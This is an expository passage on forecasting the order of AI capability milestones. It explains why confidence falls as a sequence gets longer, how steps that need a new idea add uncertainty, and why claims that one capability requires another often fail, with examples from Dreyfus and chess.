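A forecast about the next step deserves the most confidence when that step builds on something that already works. If agents can finish four-hour programming tasks, we can be well over 90% sure that they will manage most eight-hour tasks of the same type before most month-long ones. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish problems that can be solved with hard work and resources from those that need a new idea, and next steps are often the kind that hard work and resources can solve. But milestones that are adjacent in a list may be unrelated. If their expected dates are only a year apart and the errors in those dates are independent, the formula gives barely better than even odds that they will arrive in the predicted order.

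Confidence in a predicted sequence should fall quickly as the sequence gets longer. A ranking of ten areas of AI research contains nine claims about which of two adjacent areas comes first. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, the whole ranking has a 39% chance. A wrong ranking may still be useful, because the first and last areas are much less likely to be swapped than two adjacent ones.

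Long sequences are also more likely to include a step that needs a new idea. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis, then unsolved, as their example of a problem where nobody could predict when it would be solved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. A forecaster who puts such a step in the middle of a sequence should be much less sure of everything that depends on it.

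A claim that one capability is impossible without another usually deserves the least confidence, because it has to be true of every method anyone might invent. Dreyfus correctly identified problems that the programs of 1965 could not solve, but he also suggested that digital computers were near their limit and that intelligent machines would have to be a different kind of machine. He did not foresee that researchers would find new methods for digital computers. The claim that chess required general intelligence failed for the same reason.

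Some claims that one capability requires another are safe because they are true by definition. For the rest, a forecaster can be confident that one capability will come first without believing that the other depends on it. For example, a forecaster in late 2026 could reasonably give a 90% chance that AI will design good experiments in most sciences before robots can do most household repairs, but almost no chance that robots need to be able to design experiments before they can mend a tap.
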